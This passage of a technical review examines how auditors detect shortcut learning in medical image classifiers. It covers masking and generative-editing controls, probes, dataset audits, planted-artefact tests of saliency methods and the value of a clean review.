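*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that the size of the bias depends on how much of the image is masked, and proposes correcting the model's outputs with adjustments fitted to masked images. It also notes that some MRI scans already contain black patches, where a black mask would change nothing.

The control patch should therefore match the mask over the marker in size, shape and fill. It should also cover something of similar contrast, because painting over bright metal changes an image more than painting over plain background. Several control patches are better than one, and a result that holds for two kinds of fill is less likely to be caused by the mask itself.

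### Editing X-rays with generative models

Generative models can make changes that look more natural. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used one to add findings such as a lung mass to real, disease-free chest X-rays, then compared the scores of four existing diagnostic models before and after the edit. All four models' scores also changed for diseases that the team had not asked the generative model to add. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

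Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut to others. However, the image editor often added more than they requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images when they asked for fluid in the lungs, and in 35–50% when they asked for other findings. A model is correct to raise its score for an enlarged heart in images that show one. These additions can't explain all of the score changes, since the editor rarely added medically unrelated findings. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, but they saw no real images for comparison, and the edits may include changes that people cannot see.

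An edit that should change nothing can serve as the control. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) include this check in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, for an editor that can alter the direction of the X-ray beam, the patient's apparent age or sex, or the presence of a device. They also use separate classifiers to check whether an edit leaves everything else unchanged. After they changed the beam direction, the classifiers' output matched the new direction in 99.6% of images, the original sex in 94.8%, and the original status for effusion (fluid around the lungs) in only 72.6%. Some of this shortfall may be due to classifier errors, but an auditor testing an effusion model would have to rule out that the edit had altered the effusion.

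### Hiding the organ

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular artefact can hide the organ and check whether the model still detects the disease. Sourget and colleagues trained separate networks on five versions of their images: the whole image, only the organ, and everything except the organ, with the last two each cut along either the organ's outline or a box around it. Using a box removes clues in the shape of the outline.

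Networks trained and tested on the same version of chest X-ray images detected effusion with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.93, even when that version hid the lungs. A simple model given only birth year, sex and beam direction scored 0.72. A radiology resident shown images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks probably used information that the resident couldn't, although the resident also found some images with nothing hidden hard to judge without knowing the beam direction.

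If the networks had learned shortcuts specific to this dataset, they should do worse on others. On X-rays from the NIH, networks trained with the lungs boxed out scored only 0.52 to 0.58. But the NIH images were whole, and these networks had never seen whole images in training, so the drop may partly reflect that mismatch. Networks trained on whole images also did poorly on the NIH X-rays, scoring 0.56 to 0.72.

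The glaucoma results looked reassuring at first because performance seemed to depend on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the disc with the cup-shaped hollow inside it. The AUROC was 0.68 for whole photographs and 0.78 for the disc alone. Hiding the disc lowered it to 0.58, or to 0.44 when a box was used to hide it. SHAP highlighted the disc too, but also the edges of the photograph, which differ between cameras.

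However, the size of the disc is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the AUROC of the networks trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. These networks evidently treated a larger area as a sign of disease. The earlier scores did not reveal this, and a heatmap that is bright on the disc cannot show whether the network uses the disc's size or the cup. The experiment included only networks trained on masked photographs, so it does not show whether networks trained on whole photographs do the same.

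### Comparing patients and hospitals

Comparing patients with and without the artefact avoids unnatural images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared pneumothorax cases with and without a chest drain. But the groups may differ in other ways. For example, patients with a drain might have had a larger pneumothorax, which is easier to see. Matching helps only with differences that the hospital recorded.

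The groups can also be very small. If a model detects 16 of 20 untreated cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. With 160 of 200, it runs from about 74% to 85%.

External validation changes the scanners, staff and patients at once, so a drop in performance doesn't identify the cause. It is more informative when the auditor already suspects that the model relies on a particular feature and can choose a hospital where that feature does not predict the disease, such as one that puts the same marker on every X-ray.

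### Probing the network's internals

A probe tests whether a network's internal representation contains information about an attribute such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's sex. The researcher freezes the trained network, removes its last layer and trains a simple new layer to predict the attribute from the numbers the remaining network produces, called an embedding.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested whether effusion networks encoded the patient's age. A probe predicted age from the networks with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The effusion networks had therefore encoded some information about age without being trained to.

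As in the photoacoustic study, encoding does not prove use. Brown and colleagues measured how unequally a model performs across ages by fitting logistic curves to its true positive and false positive rates. If the slopes per year of age are $b_1$ and $b_0$, the disparity over $\Delta a$ years is

$$e^{s\,\Delta a} - 1, \qquad s = \frac{|b_1| + |b_0|}{2}$$

Some networks were trained on data in which patients with and without effusion had similar ages, and others on data with an exaggerated age gap of 11.2 years. Among networks with nearly the same probe error (8.5 to 9.5 years), the disparity per decade (strictly, a change in odds) was 1.6% with the balanced data and 47% with the exaggerated gap, so a probe alone could not have separated the two groups.

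### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Brown and colleagues test whether encoding age contributes to unequal performance by varying how strongly a network encodes it. Their method, shortcut testing (ShorT), gives the network a second output, which predicts age. Training on this output can strengthen the age information in the shared layers, or suppress it if the sign of the output's gradient is reversed. They trained 125 networks, using five random starts at each of 25 settings. If the networks that encode more age information also perform more unequally across ages, the encoding is probably part of the cause.

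| Prediction and attribute | Training data | Rank correlation | Shortcut detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | −0.224 (p = 0.016) | Yes |
| Effusion, age | Exaggerated age gap | −0.668 (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| Effusion, age | Balanced ages | 0.116 (p = 0.22) | No |
| Acne, age | Original | −0.177 (p = 0.075) | No |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.469 (p < 0.001) | Yes |

For age, a negative correlation indicates a shortcut, because a larger probe error means weaker encoding. For race, a positive correlation indicates a shortcut, because the team measured encoding by how well the probe performed.

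The effusion results are convincing because the correlation changed in the expected direction when the data changed. The acne result is less clear. Its correlation is close to the one for effusion in the original data, but only one of the two is significant at the usual 5% level. Training more networks could change that conclusion.

Brown and colleagues also define a shortcut differently from most researchers. Age can be medically relevant, so they count its influence as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. ShorT detects such an influence but doesn't measure its size. An auditor who has only the finished model cannot run ShorT, because it tests a training procedure.

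### When detectors disagree

Cajas and colleagues combined more than 20 detection methods in a toolkit, ShortKit-ML, and benchmarked the 13 that need only embeddings and labels, including probes, clustering and fairness measures. On CheXpert, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on the network, and 6 or 7 flagged age and race. Three of the detectors also flagged a shortcut every time in artificial data that had none. Without them, the counts fall to 3–5 of 10 for sex and 3–4 of 10 for age and race.

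The linear probe detected sex in six of the seven CheXpert networks but never detected race, while a clustering method detected both in all seven. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode sex linearly and race in a more scattered way. If so, an auditor who used only a linear probe would wrongly conclude that the embeddings contain no information about race.

False alarms could also explain part of the disagreement. A detector based on frequencies flagged race in all seven networks, but it also flagged every artificial dataset without a shortcut when the embeddings had 512 dimensions, and at least one of the seven networks has embeddings with 768. However, false-alarm rates from artificial data may not carry over to real images. A geometric detector flagged every artificial dataset without a shortcut at 256 dimensions and above, but it never flagged the X-ray data.

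Requiring at least seven detectors to agree removed the false alarms on artificial data but missed the weakest planted shortcuts. On MIMIC-CXR, a second chest X-ray collection, no attribute met this threshold in the full set of patients. Cajas and colleagues treat a detection only as a reason to investigate further.

### Auditing the dataset before training

Developers can look for likely shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool for this from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. ICT&health reported on it in July 2026 in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*. In a study that drew on hundreds of trained models, a forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified planted artefacts that were almost invisible.

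G-AUDIT ranks the recorded attributes by two measures. Utility is how much an attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If 80% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 10% at another of equal size, the uncertainty about a patient's label is 0.99 bits. Knowing the patient's hospital reduces it by 0.40 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts for chance and the number of categories, so its values are on a different scale.

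Detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. When the disease affects the image, the team trains separate networks for patients with and without the disease, so that neither network can infer the attribute from the disease.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
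|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size are medically irrelevant to cancer, but they can indicate the camera or the clinic. The networks could recover the original height and width even though the team had resized every image to the same dimensions.

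To estimate the possible harm, the team added an artificial mark of varying utility to the images, trained models on them, and then reversed the link between mark and disease in the test images. When the mark had the same utility as the highest-ranked attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because the mark was perfectly detectable and correlations rarely reverse completely in real hospitals.

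The tool can only rank attributes that somebody recorded. ICT&health gives the example of a clinic that often placed rulers beside lesions, but rulers were not among the attributes in the skin analysis. Drenkow and colleagues say their procedure would have detected the chest drain problem automatically, but it could have done so only if someone had labelled the drains. A real sign of disease can also score high on both measures, so a medical expert has to review the ranking.

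### Choosing a test

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Must someone name the shortcut first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps and surrogates | Outputs or internals, depending on the method | Computing and reading many explanations | No, but someone has to recognize it |
| Removing or inserting an artefact | Outputs | Editing images and controls | Yes |
| Generative editing | Outputs and a suitable editor | Expert checks of the edits | Yes |
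| Hiding the organ | Outputs and organ outlines | Low, unless it involves retraining | No, only the relevant region |
| Comparing subgroups | Outputs and labels for the artefact | Labelling patients | Yes |
| External validation | Outputs | Collecting data elsewhere | No |
| Probe | Embeddings and attribute labels | Training one small layer | Yes |
| ShorT | Training data and code | 125 trained networks per experiment in the main study | Yes |
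| Dataset audit | Training data and recorded attributes | Training networks to predict each attribute | It must be among the recorded attributes |

An outside auditor who can use a model only through the vendor's interface can still remove or insert artefacts, hide the organ and compare subgroups, using images from the hospital that plans to use the model. The developer would have to supply embeddings for a probe and run the dataset audit. The audit takes one run per dataset and task, however many models the developer then trains. If nobody recorded the scanner or the clinic, neither the probe nor the dataset audit can test for them directly, and the auditor must rely more on hiding the organ and on data from other hospitals.

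## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

In most of the successful searches, the investigators already had a reason to suspect a shortcut. Real diagnostic models are a poor test of whether explanations also help when nobody suspects a shortcut, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a real model uses. If its heatmaps look normal, the model may be sound, or it may use a shortcut that the heatmaps don't show.

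Researchers get around this by planting a shortcut. They train one model on images in which an artefact predicts the label and another on images in which it doesn't, and check that only the first model relies on the artefact. Then they compare the two models' explanations. If the explanations look the same, an auditor who receives only the faulty model has little chance of noticing the problem.

### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

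Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran the test that much of the later work responds to. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. Their experiments used three tasks: classifying a child's stage of growth into one of five categories from a hand X-ray (12,282 training images), grading arthritis from knee X-rays (5,778 training images), and recognizing ten breeds of dog.

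For each faulty model, the team added an artefact to the training images of one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The artefact was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The team classed the tag and stripes as visible artefacts and the blur as non-visible.

A model trained on such images may still ignore the artefact, so the team measured its reliance with a spurious score:

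$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x+a)=c \,\big|\, f(x)\neq c\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for an image $x$ without the artefact, $x+a$ is the same image with the artefact added, and $c$ is the class that had the artefact in training. If a model assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 900 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.90. Models counted as faulty if they scored above 0.85, and as clean if they scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class.

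These cut-offs exclude models that rely only partly on a shortcut. Real models can fall in between. For example, the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues used information about which hospital a patient came from, but still ranked patients within each hospital fairly well. The faulty models in this test were extreme cases, which should have made them easier to detect.

### How similar the heatmaps were

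The team computed four kinds of heatmap: input gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over 50 noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They used the structural similarity index to compare heatmaps. The index is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two images of random noise. As a rule of thumb, they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

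They used the index in three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares the faulty model's heatmap for an image with the artefact to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the artefact. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and clean models' heatmaps for images without the artefact. A high value is bad, because an auditor who saw only such images would get no warning.
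- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for images with the artefact. A high value is bad, because the clean model then looks as suspicious as the faulty one. A variant compares the clean model's heatmap to the ideal one.

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Artefact and measure | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
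| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, clean model against ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was present and the model relied on it. They hardly marked the blur, even though the faulty model depended on it almost completely. Guided backpropagation worked best for a known tag, but its heatmaps for the two models were also very similar on untagged X-rays. This fits with weight-randomization tests in which such heatmaps barely depended on the network's upper layers.

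The clean models' heatmaps highlighted the tag too. With input gradients, the faulty model's heatmaps had a similarity to the ideal of 0.65, compared with 0.56 for the clean model's, a small difference for an auditor to notice by eye. For the dog breeds, the clean model's gradient heatmaps matched the tag better (0.76) than the faulty model's (0.71).

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the heatmaps give no warning when the auditor sees only untagged images. But by their own rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar. The conclusion may still be right, because two clean models could also produce rather different heatmaps, and an auditor with a single model has nothing to compare it with. A value like 0.37 can't support either reading without a baseline for how similar two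 clean models' heatmaps are.

### Concepts and influential training images

The team also tested concept activation vectors. The medical concepts were six regions of the hand and wrist that radiologists examine. The scores revealed the faulty model's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the team added that shortcut as a concept, but with the medical concepts alone, the scores for the faulty and clean models did not differ significantly. The method raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did, but it missed the blur even when the team tested for it.

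Software that finds concepts automatically could remove the need to name the shortcut. The team tried one such program, ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The remaining method ranks the training images by their influence on one prediction. It can lead an auditor to suspect a tag, but only if the auditor chooses a tagged X-ray and notices that the most influential training images also have tags. The usual quality score for such rankings can mislead, because it measures how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. The planted artefact raised that share, so the faulty model looked better.

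### Would people have rejected the faulty model?

Similarity scores can't show what a person would conclude, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

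| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants became less sure of the model but did not reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Those who had a warning and saw heatmaps still gave it a median of 3.

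"Ineffective" is a slightly harsh summary of these results. Participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores without a warning gave the clean model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, so the explanations made some difference. An auditor who moves from "probably" to "unsure" might order another test, an option the rating scale didn't offer. But medians on a five-point scale are a rough measure. Participants who got a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model above the clean one, which is probably noise.

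The participants were judging dogs, and most were not professional machine learning researchers or practitioners. But medical training may not help much. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which a model's bias worsened clinicians' diagnoses even though the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

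### What an auditor's sample contains

The cause-for-concern measure assumes that the auditor sees only images without the artefact. This is realistic if the developer supplies a cleaned set of examples, or if the auditor's hospital doesn't use the tag. But an auditor who draws images from the developer's own test data will usually see the artefact, because a shortcut has to be fairly common there to raise the model's score. If a tenth of the images have the tag, a random sample of 50 heatmaps will include about five with the tag, and the chance of getting none is 0.5%.

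The known-signal measure is more relevant for such an auditor. Its name is a little misleading, because it only requires that the image contain the artefact, and an auditor can look at a tagged image without having thought about tags before. With values of 0.65 to 0.81, the heatmap would probably draw attention to the tag.

This objection weakens the claim that explanations can't reveal an unknown visible shortcut, but it makes false alarms more important, because the auditor would often see the tag highlighted in a clean model's heatmaps too. A false alarm is easy to rule out if the auditor can simply paint over the tag and score the image again. It is much harder to rule out if nobody can edit the suspected feature cleanly. The objection also doesn't show that heatmaps can reveal blur, which they missed even in images that had it.

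The auditor also has to compute the heatmap for the class that the artefact predicts. This is simple for a model that detects one disease, but a model that sorts X-rays into five stages of growth has five possible heatmaps for each X-ray, and only the pre-puberty heatmap would be expected to show the tag.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asking whether explanations contain any trace of an unknown shortcut, even if people can't see that trace. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models, then used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

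The images were simple computer-generated shapes, some flat and some three-dimensional, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the artefact. Each cell in the table gives the figure for flat shapes first and the figure for three-dimensional shapes second.

| Artefact | Integrated gradients | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
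| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. The most surprising result came from images that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class the artefact predicted. Cardozo and colleagues say that heatmaps of these images look unremarkable. Yet from these heatmaps, the classifier identified whether the model was faulty with at least 98% accuracy for the three-dimensional shapes, but only 59–69% for the flat shapes.

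Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the older similarity measures. They tested artificial heatmaps, and the known-signal measure scored 1.000 for ideal heatmaps and 0.965 for pure noise. The divergence scores were 0.82 and 0.51. Scoring noise almost as high as an ideal heatmap is a serious weakness, but it may be smaller for X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.001 between two images of random noise, so the index probably depends a lot on the kind of image or how the software scales it.

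The reply shows that the information exists, but not that an auditor could use it. The classifier learned from 140 models already sorted into faulty and clean, all with the same artefact. An auditor who could build such a collection would already have identified the shortcut. The experiments trained and tested on one artefact at a time, so they don't show whether a classifier trained on tags and stripes would also recognize models that rely on, say, a scanner's noise pattern, which would make the method much more useful. The claim that people can't see the difference also comes from looking at the heatmaps, not from an experiment with readers.

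### Planted artefacts in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested a wider range of methods on a more realistic task, detecting an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area at the bottom of the image to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. The test images had the artefact in the same proportion, so the AUROC rose with contamination. It reached almost 1 when every positive image had the artefact, so an auditor who saw only the AUROC would have preferred the worst model.

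Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artefact's pixels that rank in the image's top 10% by attribution. A second measure checks whether the explanation changes when the artefact does. Both use only images in which adding the artefact changes the diagnosis.

SHAP worked extremely well on the tag but much less well on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues explain that SHAP's superpixels can easily cover a small tag completely, but long thin lines are harder to cover. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation performed poorly. Attri-Net gave the best balance. It maps the evidence for each disease, then uses a simple formula to make the diagnosis from those maps, so the explanation is part of the model rather than post hoc. It was the only method that highlighted the lines in a way people could interpret.

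Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty models. This is probably true of SHAP for tags, and Sourget and colleagues later chose it for their chest X-rays because of these results. However, the study had no human readers, and its measure uses the artefact's exact location, which an auditor wouldn't know. The measure also doesn't penalize bright areas elsewhere, so a heatmap that also draws the eye to other regions could still score 1. Attri-Net has to be built into a model from the start, so it can't explain an ordinary network that has already been trained.

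One criticism of guided backpropagation also seems too severe. Sun and colleagues expect a good method to score 0 for sensitivity when the training data didn't contain the artefact, but guided backpropagation scored about the same with or without it. However, they only included images in which the artefact changed the diagnosis. The artefact therefore affected even a model trained without it, so a faithful heatmap should highlight it.

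### Bright features in heatmaps of clean models

A tag or a watermark is bright and has sharp edges, so a heatmap might highlight it for that reason alone. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
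- In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the animal.
- In the third version, no image had it.

The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on new confounded images and 0.79 on balanced images, while the balanced networks stayed at about 0.89 on every version. If attributions reflect what a model has learned, the watermark should have received much more attribution in the confounded networks than in the balanced networks.

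The attribution given to the watermark barely depended on whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data. For each heatmap, the team divided the average attribution inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for images with a watermark and about 1 for images without one, whichever data the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the choice between confounded and balanced training data explained 2–3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network, gave a similar pattern. The watermark received the most attribution in networks trained without any watermarked images.

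The team then reversed the colour encoding, so that larger numbers stood for darker pixels. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but two of the five attribution methods now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did so too, except in networks trained on images without watermarks. This fits the method's tendency to give little attribution to pixels close to the baseline.

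A heatmap that highlights a watermark may be accurate even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut. A network trained on balanced data may detect the watermark in order to subtract it from the picture underneath. An auditor who called this a shortcut would be wrong, and removing the network's response to the watermark could make its performance worse.

These results cast doubt on how researchers have interpreted some well-known successes, including the horse images with photographers' watermarks. Clark and colleagues used two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation with the same settings as the horse study, and found that the heatmaps highlight a watermark whether or not the watermark predicts the label. The horse model may well have relied on the watermark, but the highlighting was weak evidence that it did.

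The study was limited to ordinary photographs, one type of network and default settings, and it ignored whether an attribution was positive or negative. Its confounded networks relied only partly on the watermark, since they still reached 0.86 on images without one. A faithful method should therefore have shown a smaller difference than in the test by Adebayo and colleagues, where reliance was nearly total. All five methods in the study pass signals back through the network, whereas LIME and the SHAP version tested by Sun and colleagues hide part of the image and score it again. Those two may be less sensitive to brightness, because hiding a conspicuous tag that the model ignores should leave the score almost unchanged.

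Salience could mislead an auditor of X-rays in two ways. A heatmap may highlight a metal marker because it is bright, even though the model doesn't rely on it, and may miss a scanner's noise pattern that the model does rely on, because the pattern is faint.

### Newer methods for invisible and unknown shortcuts

Some recent methods can detect shortcuts that people can't see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compare many heatmaps statistically instead of looking at them one by one. In one experiment, they trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs, using 9,950 X-rays of women with fluid and men without it, and 50 X-rays of the opposite combinations. They trained a second network to predict the patient's sex and a third to detect fluid from balanced data.

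The team divided each network's heatmaps into regions and ranked the regions by typical importance. They then measured how closely the audited network's ranking matched the sex network's, after controlling for the balanced network's ranking. A high partial correlation means the audited network is probably using signs of the patient's sex. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92 for the biased networks, and it fell towards zero as the team made the training data more balanced. In the main type of network, a probe for sex could not distinguish biased from balanced training, with an AUROC of 0.92 for the most biased data and 0.91 for balanced data.

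Nobody has to see the shortcut for the method to work, but someone has to suspect that it is sex, record each patient's sex and train two more networks. The edited X-rays used by Xing and colleagues have a similar restriction. They can expose a model's reliance on the beam direction without an unbiased test set, but the approach also assumes that there are no unrecorded confounders.

Clustering heatmaps is the main way to search for shortcuts without first naming a suspected one. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested whether one such method, SpRAy, could identify which images had an artefact, using small datasets with very strong planted correlations. It struggled with complex features and when very few images broke the correlation. The second condition is common in medicine and is also when a network is most likely to learn a shortcut.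 Delzer and Bender knew of no broadly suitable alternative apart from labelling images by hand.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) suggests another approach, which is to check whether a model has stopped using the features it should use. The experiment planted a shortcut in ordinary photographs at four rates. As networks relied more on the shortcut, their accuracy on clean images fell, and so did the attribution that the paper's method gave to real concepts in the image. The correlation between the two was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other, while none of the three versions of a competing method tracked the change on both. An auditor would need to name only the medical features that should matter, not the shortcut. But the auditor would also need comparable clean models to know whether one model's attribution to those features is low.

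*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses unknown shortcuts that vary from image to image. It intervenes on suspicious regions inside the trained model and checks whether performance changes. This is a sensible precaution given the salience results, since it doesn't treat a highlighted region alone as evidence.

### What a clean result is worth

When a review of explanations finds nothing suspicious, its value depends on how often such reviews catch a shortcut and how often they raise a false alarm. None of the tests above measured these rates for auditors of diagnostic models, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 30% of models rely on a shortcut. A review raises the alarm for 60% of those models, and also for 30% of the models without a shortcut. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

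| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| No shortcut | 210 | 490 | 700 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

Of the 610 models with a clean result, 120 (about 20%) have a shortcut. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a shortcut from 30% to about 20%, which is useful but far from enough to clear a model. An alarm raises the probability only to 46%, so more than half of the alarms are false.

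In general, if a share $p$ of models have a shortcut, the review catches a share $s$ of them, and the false-alarm rate is $r$, then

$$P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{clean result}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-r)}$$

The next table keeps $p$ at 30% and changes the other two rates.

| Shortcuts caught | False alarms | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 20% | 46% |
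| 60% | 5% | 15% | 84% |
| 90% | 30% | 6% | 56% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more informative but changes the value of a clean result only a little. A clean result becomes convincing mainly when the review misses very few shortcuts. With the false-alarm rate still at 30%, the review would have to catch more than 91% of shortcuts to bring the probability of a shortcut after a clean result below 5%. In the last row, the review raises the alarm equally often for models with and without shortcuts, so its result gives no information about whether a model uses one.

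A second clean review would lower the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 12% if its errors were independent of the first review's. Two heatmap methods that both respond to brightness are likely to miss the same faint shortcut, so adding the second would lower the probability by less. Hiding the organ or testing on another hospital's images is more likely to fail in different cases from a heatmap.

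The average catch rate can also hide large differences between kinds of shortcut. Suppose half of the 300 faulty models rely on something visible, such as a tag, and the review catches 90% of these. The other half rely on something like scanner noise, and the review flags only 30% of these, the same rate as for clean models. The overall catch rate is still 60%. After a clean result, the probability of a visible shortcut falls from 15% to about 2%, while the probability of an invisible one rises from 15% to 17%. An auditor who reports a clean review should therefore state which kinds of shortcut the explanations could have shown.

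## Checking that an explanation is faithful and that readers can use it

An explanation can mislead an auditor if its numbers do not reflect what the model did, or if the auditor draws the wrong conclusion from accurate numbers. In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) divide any explanation into evidence from the model and a person's interpretation of it. Researchers can check the evidence with a computer, but they need experiments with people to check the interpretation.

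### Randomizing the weights

A heatmap can't show what a model has learned if it looks the same for a model that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the heatmap at each stage. Heatmaps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation hardly changed and closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

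With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomized several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative attributions disappeared almost at once. The method multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture itself remains visible in the heatmap. Someone who looks only at the outline could easily accept a heatmap from a useless network.

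In a related test, networks memorized training labels that had been randomly shuffled, as if diagnoses had been assigned to scans at random. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing that applied to new images.

Whether a method passes a test can depend on the images and the criterion for passing. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on networks that detect pneumothorax or pneumonia in chest X-rays. A method passed if randomizing the whole network changed its heatmap more than switching to a different X-ray did. Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, while XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image, failed on both.

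*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task, which probably explains such reversals. In its experiments with images of several objects, only one of which determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. An auditor should therefore ask for the test to be run on the model and images under review instead of relying on a published list of good methods.

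Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a pass shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights, and such a heatmap can still miss a shortcut. Input gradients, for example, pass the test, but in the planted-shortcut experiments they barely marked the blur that the faulty networks relied on.

### Deleting and restoring pixels
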